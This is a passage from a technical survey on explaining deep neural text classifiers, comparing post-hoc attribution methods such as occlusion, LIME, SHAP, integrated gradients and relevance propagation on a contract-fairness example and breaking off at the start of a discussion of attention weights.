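# Explaining deep neural text classifiers: post-hoc attributions and built-in justifications

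## What a text classifier does and what an explanation of it claims

A text classifier is a model that takes a passage of text and returns a probability for each label in a fixed set. Mail programs use classifiers to catch spam, and consumer advocates have started to use them to find unfair terms in online contracts. Many of the most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which perform a long series of calculations using millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values come from training on labelled examples. Such a network outputs a label and a probability, but no reason that a lawyer or a doctor would recognise as one. Researchers have tried to supply the reason either by working it out after the decision or by building a model that has to produce a reason as part of making the decision. With both approaches, the stated reason may sound right without having produced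 the decision.

In May 2017, the terms of service of Academia.edu, a website where researchers post their papers, gave the company the right "to discontinue or terminate the Site and Services" and to end the contract itself "at any time and without prior notice". European consumer law counts a term as unfair if it causes a significant imbalance between the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues (2020), in *Memory networks for consumer protection*, report that legal experts who read 100 such contracts marked this clause as clearly unfair, both because it lets the provider terminate without stating any grounds and because it lets the provider do so without notice.

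### From words to a probability

Suppose a classifier has to label that clause as fair or unfair. A common starting point is BERT, a model from Google that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced as a general base for language tasks. The software first cuts the clause into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front of them. It then turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, by adding together learned vectors for the token and for its position. (A third vector marks which of two sentences the token belongs to, which matters only when the input is a pair.)

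These vectors pass through a transformer encoder, a stack of twelve layers that each update every token's vector using all the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) describes the arithmetic. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It multiplies one token's query with another token's key to get a single number, scales that number down, and converts the results into weights that add up to one. It then adds the weighted sum of all the values to the token's old vector and passes the result through a small network to produce the token's new vector. After one layer, the vector for "notice" can already contain some information about "without", and after twelve, every token's vector can contain some information about the whole clause.

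Only the final vector of the classification token goes on to the output. The classifier has one row of weights per label, and multiplying the vector by a row gives that label's raw score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. If the logit for "unfair" is 4.4 above the logit for "fair", the classifier gives the clause a 98.8 percent probability of being unfair. This doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier is right 988 times in 1,000. As Roitman points out, the usual training does not directly optimise for probabilities that match real frequencies, so engineers often have to correct the probabilities afterwards.

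Training has two stages. In pre-training, the developers hid 15 percent of the tokens in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia and adjusted the parameters so that the model could predict the hidden tokens from the words on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one passage followed another. In fine-tuning, the developers of a particular classifier run the model on labelled examples and adjust all 110 million parameters to reduce a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The only new parameters are the output weights, 1,536 of them for two labels.

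The loss depends only on that one probability. A model that gives "unfair" 98.8 percent has a loss of 0.012 however it computed that probability, and the lawyers' two reasons are not part of the calculation. The Academia.edu clause also contains the phrase "at its sole discretion". If unfair clauses in the training contracts happened to contain that phrase, a network could reach a low loss by relying on it instead of the missing notice.

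Nobody can read a word's contribution directly from BERT's weights either. An older kind of classifier counts words and gives each word its own weight, so anyone can look up the contribution of "notice". BERT's output weights apply to 768 numbers that nobody has assigned a meaning. Devlin and colleagues note that the classification vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning.

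Large language models can write out reasons in prose, but they have not made this pipeline obsolete. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares fine-tuned BERT-family encoders with two prompted language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four standard datasets. The scores below are macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each label equal weight.

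| Dataset | Best encoder | Best prompted language model |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 94.84 | 96.48 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of phrases) | 94.42 | 94.41 |
| AG News (topics) | 94.63 | 91.35 |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 99.40 | 98.83 |

A million requests cost between $5 and $33 with the encoders and between $192 and $2,702 with the language models. Newer language models may well have closed the gaps in accuracy, and prices change. The prompts in this comparison asked only for a label, so the language models, like the encoders, gave no reasons. The encoders expose their logits and probabilities, which are useful for measuring how a decision shifts when the text changes.

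### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Someone who asks why the classifier called the Academia.edu clause unfair could be given an explanation or a justification. An explanation identifies what in the input or the model produced the decision. A justification gives reasons why the label is right by some standard, such as a law or a written policy, regardless of what produced the decision. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the same contrast as two questions, how the system arrived at its prediction and why anybody should believe it. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise notes that a justification gives people reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how it was made.

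The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) applies the distinction to human action, separating reasons that favour an act from reasons that moved the person who did it. Its example is a British finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. Reducing child obesity is a good reason for the tax, but a corrupt minister might introduce it because it helps her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The obesity argument would still justify the tax, but it wouldn't explain why she introduced it. A classifier can be in a similar position when its label is correct and the lawyers' reasons for that label are good, but its output depended on the phrase "sole discretion".

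Giving a legal reason for a decision also typically means citing a rule or standard broader than the decision itself, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer observes in a passage quoted in *The Case Against Explainability* (2023). The complaint about missing grounds is such a reason, since it would count against any contract that gave none. A finding that the word "notice" raised one network's probability for one clause applies only to that network and that clause. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that the contributions of input features do not automatically amount to a legal or ethical justification. Usage varies, however, and *The Case Against Explainability* treats an explanation as one part of a justification, which makes cases like the corrupt minister's harder to describe.

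Whether someone needs the justification or the explanation depends on their task. A consumer group preparing a court case needs the justification, but an engineer deciding whether the classifier will work on next year's contracts needs the explanation, because a network that relies on a stock phrase may fail once companies reword it.

### Where the reason comes from and what form it takes

A post-hoc explanation is computed after the decision, for a model that was not designed to explain itself. A built-in explanation comes from a part of the model that the decision is meant to pass through, such as a component that selects a few phrases and passes only those to the classifier. Post-hoc methods dominate work on models like BERT. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight methods for encoder-only models, all of them post-hoc.

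The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that models should be interpretable by design because their explanations are then more faithful to what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still has to be verified, and that a built-in explanation should be tested in the same way as a post-hoc one. This caution seems right, since a diagram of a model may show the decision passing through a certain component while the information that matters reaches the output by another route.

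Explanations also differ in form. An attribution is a score for each input word, meant to indicate how much the word contributed to the decision. A highlighted rationale is the subset of words that a person or model marks as evidence for a label, such as "at any time" and "without prior notice". An expert reason is a sentence in which a specialist states why the label applies. Ruggeri and colleagues call such sentences "legal rationales", a term easily confused with highlighted rationales. Besides usually differing in length, an expert reason can cite something missing from the text, which highlighting can't mark. Half of the lawyers' complaint about the Academia.edu clause is that it gives no grounds for termination.

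### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two standards for judging an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. An explanation can meet either standard without meeting the other.

Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a second model, a text generator, that learns from explanations written by people and then produces one for each of the classifier's decisions. If it were trained on the lawyers' sentences, it could produce a fluent remark about missing grounds for the Academia.edu clause. It could produce the same remark if the classifier had relied only on "sole discretion", because it is trained to imitate what lawyers write. Nothing guarantees that its explanations are connected to the classifier's computation.

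The opposite case comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier, a support vector machine rather than a deep network, was right on 94 percent of posts held back from training. LIME, the paper's method for scoring words, attributed one prediction to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are scraps of message headers unrelated to religion. This explanation is absurd as an argument about the post but believable as a description of the classifier, since "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples and 99 percent of those belonged to "Atheism". Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that such scores are locally faithful, meaning that they match the model's behaviour on texts close to the one in question. Even so, the implausible explanation was the useful one,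 because it revealed that the classifier would fail on posts without those headers.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do serious harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes gives the model's actual reasons. They suggest that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case.

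On their view, asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help users do their job does not measure faithfulness either. For example, a system could highlight random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights would show what the classifier used. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to work on the model itself, for example by deleting the highlighted words and measuring the change in predicted probability.

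Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for judging faithfulness by degree rather than calling an explanation simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation short of the full computation leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

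### What people expect of an explanation

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who asked for it. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, because he thought AI researchers mostly followed their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. His first finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and the answer depends on the alternative they have in mind.

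In the contracts, the explanation for a label depends on which other label it is compared with. The Academia.edu clause is unfair rather than fair because the company alone can end the contract. It is clearly unfair rather than potentially unfair because it gives no grounds and no notice. DeviantArt, an online art community, reserved the right to close accounts that had been inactive for a long time, and the lawyers marked that clause as only potentially unfair because it states a ground. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller adds that explaining why something happened rather than simply not happening would mean listing all of its causes, which is hardly ever what anyone wants.

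People also expect an explanation to include only one or two of a great many causes, and certain biases guide which ones they select. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities or statistical generalisations. Explanation is also social, part of a conversation in which the speaker takes account of what the listener already believes.

Ruggeri and colleagues use these findings to argue for expert reasons. A consumer who is told that a system has detected a termination clause "with 98.8 percent confidence" still doesn't know what might be wrong with the clause. A sentence about missing grounds explains this, and Ruggeri and colleagues regard it as a step towards causal explanation. The lawyers consider the clause unfair because the grounds are missing, but the sentence cannot establish whether their absence also caused the network's output, however well it suits its reader. Miller allows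 that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes serve better than the true cause when the aim is to win a user's trust. The judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, however, needs the true cause.

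## Scoring the words of the input after the decision

To find out why a fine-tuned BERT gave the Academia.edu clause a 98.8 percent probability of being unfair, an engineer can start with the words that raised that probability. But different attribution methods can give the same word very different scores, and the reasons are easier to see in a classifier much smaller than BERT.

Suppose a classifier responds to only two cues, "terminate" and "without notice". Let a equal 1 if a clause contains "terminate" and 0 otherwise, and let b do the same for "without notice". An either-cue classifier could compute f = min(1, a + b), so one cue is enough for a score of 1. A both-cues classifier could compute f = a × b, which is 1 only when the cues appear together. Both classifiers give a score of 1 to a clause that contains both cues, and an attribution method has to credit that score to the cues.

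### Deleting one word at a time

The most direct method is to remove a word, run the classifier again and record how far the output falls. Researchers call this occlusion or leave-one-out:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the idea to language by measuring how much erasing a word changes the log-likelihood of the correct label. It also used reinforcement learning to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. Occlusion requires one run of the classifier per word, plus one on the intact text. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), You, Zeng and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for modern deep models, although a 40-token clause needs only 41 runs.

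In the either-cue classifier, deleting "terminate" leaves the output at 1 because "without notice" is still there, and deleting "without notice" has the same result. Occlusion therefore gives both cues an attribution of 0, even though they are the only words the classifier uses. In the both-cues classifier, deleting either cue lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each cue gets an attribution of 1, and the attributions add up to twice the output.

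Deleting whole phrases would catch some of this redundancy, but the result then depends on how the engineer groups the words. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) shows that covering an image with patches of different sizes produces noticeably different attribution maps. A feature inside a deleted patch can also receive credit for an interaction in which it plays no part, as *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves. If an engineer deletes "without prior notice" as a block and gives all three words the block's score, "prior" gets credit for any interaction between "without" and "notice".

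A word's score also depends on whether it measures the change in probability or in logits. The softmax function flattens out near 100 percent, so a word that lowers the gap between the logits from 4.4 to 3.4 lowers the probability only from 98.8 to 96.8 percent. The same one-point fall, from 1 to 0, would lower it from 73 to 50 percent. Measuring probabilities therefore gives small scores throughout a text that the classifier labels with near certainty, so an engineer may prefer to measure logits.

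A harder problem is that deleting words leaves text nobody would write. A clause that ends "at any time and without prior" may get a lower score because "notice" was important, or because the classifier was not trained on such fragments. The same problem arises with images, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes a proposal to fill the gap with plausible content from a generative model instead of a grey patch. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) address the problem by training their language model, Steerling-8B, on texts with randomly masked tokens, so that it learns a representation of a position with no information. BERT's pre-training also hides tokens, but fine-tuning normally uses complete texts, so the finished classifier may respond unpredictably to a mask.

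### Fitting a simple model to many deletions

LIME, the method that exposed the message headers in the newsgroup classifier, deletes many words at once and looks for a pattern in the results. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text by a list of ones and zeros that record which words are present. The software draws a random number of words to keep, picks them at random, runs the classifier on what remains, and repeats this thousands of times. It then fits a linear model g, with one weight per word, by minimising

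Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the sampled texts z. D is the cosine distance between a sample and the original text x, and σ sets how quickly a sample loses influence as more words disappear. To keep the explanation short, the software first selects K words with the lasso, a type of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits their weights, which are the attributions.

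The two-cue classifiers have only four possible inputs, so LIME's scores are easy to work out by hand. If all four inputs have equal weight, the best linear fit gives each cue 0.5 in both classifiers. If σ is so small that the text with neither cue has almost no weight, the scores approach 0 in the either-cue classifier and 1 in the both-cues classifier, as with occlusion. Nothing about the classifier determines which σ is right. Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP, point out that LIME's settings are chosen heuristically.

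Because LIME chooses which words to delete at random, another run can produce different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this noise because distant samples count for little. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Users can easily check for noise by running LIME several times with different random seeds, and any word whose weight changes sign deserves little trust.

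Taking more samples does not fix every problem with LIME. The average sample keeps only about half of the words, so most of the classifier's outputs are for fragments such as "discontinue Site Services any without". A linear model may also fit the classifier poorly even close to the original text, though LIME can report how well the two match on the samples. Because the text version treats the input as a bag of words, all occurrences of "terminate" share one weight. In 2016, an explanation from 5,000 samples took under three seconds for a random forest on a laptop and about ten minutes for a large image network.

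### Dividing the score among the words

Game theory has a standard way to divide a payment among people who earned it together. Let the players join one at a time, credit each with the change in earnings when he or she joins, and average over every possible order. The result is the Shapley value. With words as the players and the classifier's output as the earnings, the score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

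The sum runs over every set S of the other words, and M is the number of words in the text. The fraction is the share of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before i.

In the either-cue classifier, the first cue added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each cue comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.5. In the both-cues classifier, the first cue adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each cue again scores 0.5.

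Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this calculation. They prove that among all methods that explain an output as a sum of word scores, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores, together with a base value for the empty input, add up to the classifier's output.
- **Missingness:** a word that isn't in the text gets 0.
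- **Consistency:** if a classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, the word's score must not fall.

The theorem applies only after someone defines the classifier's output when a word is missing. SHAP uses the expected output given the remaining words. That expectation is hard to compute, so the software often assumes that features are independent and fills each gap without regard to the surrounding words. But words depend heavily on their neighbours. After "without prior", a contract is likely to continue with "notice" or "consent", so filling the gap with a random word produces another unrealistic text.

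The number of sets is also enormous. A text of 20 words has about a million subsets and a text of 40 words over a trillion. Kernel SHAP therefore samples some of them and fits a linear model, exactly as LIME does, but with weights that recover the Shapley values:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

Here s is the number of words kept and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose them. In a 20-word text, a sample with only one word missing or only one word left has a weight of 0.05, while a sample with ten words missing has a weight of about one millionth. LIME gives less weight to nearly empty texts, whereas Kernel SHAP weights them as heavily as nearly complete ones, so a SHAP score partly reflects how the classifier behaves on one or two isolated words.

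### Following the gradient

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP can all treat the classifier as a sealed box. An engineer who has the network's parameters can instead run the backward pass that training uses, which computes how the output would respond to a tiny change in every input number at once. The simplest attribution built on it is gradient times input:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In BERT, xᵢ is a token's vector of 768 numbers, and the token's score is the sum of the 768 products. Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is.

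Ancona and colleagues explain multiplying the gradient by the input with a linear forecast of a person's capital from two investments, x₁ and x₂, where C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, are the amounts that an extra unit of each investment would add. If the person puts 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the products are 105,000 and 10,000, so the first investment produced most of the capital. The multiplication turns the effect of a small change in a feature into an estimate of the feature's effect compared with its absence.

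That estimate fails under saturation, where the output has stopped rising. In the either-cue classifier at (1, 1), the sum a + b is 2, well above the cap of 1. A small change to either cue doesn't change the output, so the gradient and both scores are zero. In the both-cues classifier, the gradient for each cue equals the value of the other, so each cue scores 1.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to avoid the problem. The engineer chooses a baseline x′, an input that should carry no information, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averaging the gradient on the way:

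IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice the software adds up gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line, and each point needs its own forward and backward pass. The scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so if the total is off, the engineer needs more points.

With a baseline of (0, 0), both cues rise together from 0 to 1. The either-cue classifier's output rises only until both cues reach one half, so each cue has a gradient of 1 for half of the path and gets a score of 0.5. In the both-cues classifier, each cue's gradient equals the other cue's current value, which averages 0.5 over the path, so each cue also gets 0.5.

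Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same result here because the two cues play identical roles. They differ for min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, again with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is always the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

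Ancona and colleagues also show that these calculations are close to occlusion. An occlusion score, too, equals the input times an average gradient, but the average covers only inputs in which that one word is scaled from zero to its full value while the other words stay unchanged. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the complete text. Much of the disagreement between these methods therefore comes from differences in the inputs at which they compute gradients.

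For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every word vector is zero. They admit that this isn't a valid input, since no word has a zero vector, but argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so zero is the limit of unimportance. A different baseline can give different scores. Suppose the baseline for the both-cues classifier is a clause that contains "terminate" but not "without notice". Integrated gradients then gives "without notice" the whole score and "terminate" nothing. This is sensible if the user wants to know why the classifier labelled this clause "unfair" but not a similar one that provides for notice. Miller found that people usually have this kind of contrast in mind when they ask for an explanation.

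Users of the method can also choose the path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists variants that replace the single baseline or use a path that isn't straight, and notes that these choices determine which features the method highlights. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that only path methods satisfy completeness and three other reasonable conditions, but the conditions allow some strange paths. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (2022) gives a counterexample that applies to the both-cues classifier. The text contains only "terminate", and the path first adds "without notice", then adds "terminate", then removes "without notice". All four conditions hold, yet "terminate" gets 1 and "without notice", which appears in neither the text nor the baseline, gets −1. The straight path gives both cues 0.

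Despite these open questions, integrated gradients has exposed faults in classifiers. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorted questions by the kind of answer they needed. The method correctly attributed the network's "numeric" classifications to the words "how many", but it also showed that the network used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

### Passing the score back through the layers

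Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the classifier's output and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it has received among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it. For an ordinary linear layer the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ + ε) ] · Rⱼ

where xᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to unit j and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, so that the word scores add up to the original output. One backward pass is enough.

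Ancona and colleagues prove that this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinear step is to set negative numbers to zero. It therefore has the same problem with saturation. In an either-cue classifier built from such steps, the rule gives both cues 0 and assigns the entire score to a constant inside the network.

Transformers contain operations for which the basic rule was never meant, above all the softmax inside attention and the multiplication of attention weights by value vectors. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived new rules for them. When the network multiplies two quantities, each receives half of the relevance, which would give the cues in the both-cues classifier 0.5 each. For softmax, with inputs zᵢ, outputs sᵢ and incoming relevance R′, the rule is

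Rᵢ = zᵢ · (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

Softmax produces equal positive outputs even when all of its inputs are zero. Achtibat and colleagues treat that default as a constant that absorbs part of the relevance, so the word scores no longer account for all of it. They report that their method, AttnLRP, was more faithful than the alternatives on several large models, including Llama 2 and Mixtral, and needed about as much computation as a single backward pass. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which studies why language models fail on realistic benchmarks, computes relevance in this family of methods through a modified form of gradient times input.

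Every such method needs a correct rule for each part of the network. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers skipped the small network that follows attention in each layer. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions ignore the encoding of word positions, and so lose the relevance that belongs to a word's position rather than to the word itself.

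You et al. found a deeper flaw in AttnLRP's rule for multiplication. Take a network that computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6, although the function is the same. Occlusion gives each number 24 in either case. They then built two versions of an image classifier with identical outputs but a different order of multiplication, and AttnLRP's scores for the two correlated at only 0.79. Integrated gradients and occlusion gave identical scores for both versions. A score that depends on the order of multiplication is hard to defend as an explanation of what a classifier does with its input, although it could still describe one particular computation.

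### What each score measures

All of these methods agree on a classifier that adds up one weight per word, provided that they share a baseline. The two-cue classifiers are not additive, and the methods' scores for them differ.

| Method | Either cue is enough | Both cues needed | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | Fall in output when this cue alone disappears |
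| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | Estimated effect of the cue, judging by a tiny change to the full text |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Average effect of adding the cue, over all orders |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Share of the total rise as both cues fade in together |

All of these scores are correct, but they are useful for different questions. A company lawyer who wonders whether removing "without notice" would get the clause past the either-cue classifier needs the occlusion score, which is correctly 0. That 0 would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the classifier uses the phrase at all. The auditor needs the Shapley value or integrated gradients. But those two methods give the same scores for both classifiers, so the lawyer can't tell from a score of 0.5 whether one cue would have been enough.

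A score for the pair of cues would distinguish the two classifiers. The quantity f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) is −1 for the either-cue classifier, where the cues duplicate each other, and +1 for the both-cues classifier, where they work only together. Integrated Hessians, one of the variants in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, extends integrated gradients to pairs in a similar way. But a 40-word clause has 780 pairs, and few people would read that many scores. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients does not explain interactions between features or the logic that the network applies to them.

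Madsen and colleagues argue that attributions often measure local sensitivity rather than the effect of a change that a person would care about. This is a fair criticism of how people use the scores, because users who see coloured words are usually not told which of the four quantities the colours represent.

### How often the methods disagree

This situation takes its name from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022), which compared explanations of the same prediction by checking whether the top-ranked features were the same and had the same order and sign. Commonly used methods often disagreed.

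Newer measurements on text classifiers are consistent with this. You et al. fine-tuned BERT on two sets of film reviews, short sentences from SST and longer reviews from IMDB, and compared the scores from several methods with those from occlusion. A correlation of 1 means that a method's scores rise and fall exactly in step with the occlusion scores.

| Method | Correlation with occlusion, SST | Correlation with occlusion, IMDB |
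|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. CP-LRP, an older method related to AttnLRP, treats attention weights as constants and passes all relevance through the value vectors. On SST, its scores agree more closely with occlusion than AttnLRP's do, and You et al. conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule is a major source of error.

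You et al. treat occlusion as the reference for a word's true contribution, but the either-cue classifier shows why a low correlation with occlusion doesn't prove that an attribution method is faulty. A long film review may contain ten words of praise, any nine of which would be enough. Occlusion then gives each word almost no credit, while integrated gradients divides the credit among them. You et al. suggest that correlated words in the longer IMDB reviews may explain why CP-LRP gains so little there, and they acknowledge that masking words may produce inputs unlike the training data. Still, a correlation of zero means that someone using an integrated-gradients map to guess which single deletion would matter most could do about as well by guessing at random.

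Methods that both divide up the total can disagree too. In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) studied a BERT-based classifier that looks for signs of dementia in transcripts of people describing a picture. They took the ten tokens that integrated gradients linked most strongly to a dementia prediction and the ten it linked most strongly to a healthy one, then checked them with a version of SHAP. The two methods agreed on the direction for only 11 of the 20 tokens, when 10 would be expected by chance, and the rank correlation was 0.362. Part of the disagreement may come from the set-up, because the integrated-gradients scores were averaged over five training runs and the SHAP scores came from one.

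The runs differed considerably. The word "cookies", which refers to an object in the picture, had an average score of 0.11 in favour of dementia, with a standard deviation of 0.19 between runs. Retraining the same model on the same data could therefore plausibly turn the word into apparent evidence against dementia. The variation may reflect real differences between the trained networks, but a doctor who saw only one network's scores wouldn't know about it.

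The SHAP results also included fragments such as "ing" and "tin" among the highest-scoring items, because BERT's vocabulary contains pieces of words. If a method's scores divide up a total, software can add the scores of the pieces to get a score for the whole word. Adding occlusion scores is less reliable, because deleting one piece may leave a different word behind, and two pieces that matter only together would each get the full score for the pair.

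### Contrast-CAT, a recent method for transformer classifiers

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, start from a complaint about methods that multiply a transformer's internal vectors by their gradients. Those vectors, called activations, contain plenty of information that has nothing to do with the label. For the review "It is very slow.", which BERT classified as negative, an earlier method of this kind called AttCAT failed to pick out "slow". Contrast-CAT subtracts the activations of a reference text that the classifier considers almost certainly not negative, such as "It is a whole lot of fun", and scores what is left:

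Iᵢ = Σ over layers of αᵢ · [ gradient · (Aᵢ − Rᵢ) ]

Aᵢ is the activation for token i in a given layer, Rᵢ is the matching activation from the reference text, and the gradient is the derivative of the label's score with respect to Aᵢ. The factor αᵢ is the average attention that the token receives, although researchers dispute whether attention weights explain anything. The calculation resembles gradient times input with a baseline, but it is done in all twelve layers and uses real sentences instead of a zero vector as the baseline.

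The software repeats this with 30 stored references per label. Each reference is a training text for which the classifier gives that label a probability below 0.001. The software then tests each map by deleting the top-scoring tokens one by one and measuring how far the label's probability falls. It averages only the maps that score at least one standard deviation above the mean on this test.

Han and colleagues tested the method with BERT on reviews from Amazon, Yelp, SST2 and IMDB, comparing it with five methods based on attention, three on relevance propagation and three on activations. For their main measure, they removed the highest-scoring 10 to 90 percent of the tokens in steps and summarised how far the label's probability fell, so a higher value is better.

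| Dataset | Contrast-CAT | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.703 | 0.560 |
| Yelp | 0.687 | 0.494 |
| SST2 | 0.654 | 0.463 |
| IMDB | 0.738 | 0.644 |

On average this is 1.3 times the best competitor's result. Contrast-CAT also came first on this measure when applied to four other transformers, including Llama-2. It took about 2 seconds per text on SST2, compared with almost 23 for TIS, the strongest competitor on three of the four datasets. The scores depend heavily on the choice of reference. When Han and colleagues took references from the same class as the text being examined, the scores fell to between 0.089 and 0.159.

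The size of the gain calls for some caution because Contrast-CAT selects its maps with a deletion test, and Han and colleagues also evaluate it with one. Without the selection step, its average over the four datasets drops from 0.696 to 0.556, and most of its advantage over TIS, which averages 0.534, disappears. Competing methods might also improve if they could generate 30 maps and keep the best. The selection is reasonable if the user wants the words whose removal lowers the probability fastest, but the resulting gain is only weak evidence that contrasting activations is itself a better way to find the evidence. The comparison also leaves out LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and AttnLRP, so it doesn't show how Contrast-CAT ranks against the methods engineers are most likely to have tried already.

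## Whether attention weights explain a decision

Contrast-CAT multiplies each token's score by the average attention that the token receives. Many earlier researchers presented the attention weights alone as the explanation. The weights require no extra computation, because the classifier has already produced them, and unlike LIME's scores, they are numbers that the classifier used. But a number can be used in a calculation without much affecting the result, and three papers published in 2019 disagreed about what this means for attention.

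### What an attention weight does

The 2019 papers studied classifiers simpler than BERT, in which the last step before the output layer is a layer of attention. An encoder first turns each word i into a vector hᵢ. The attention layer computes a score from each vector, converts the scores into weights αᵢ with softmax, and adds up the weighted vectors:

h = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

Only the sum h goes on to the output layer. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they can look like each word's share of the decision. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) quotes a 2016 paper for what was then the common view: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models."

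With two labels, the gap between the logits is also a weighted sum, apart from a constant:

gap = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

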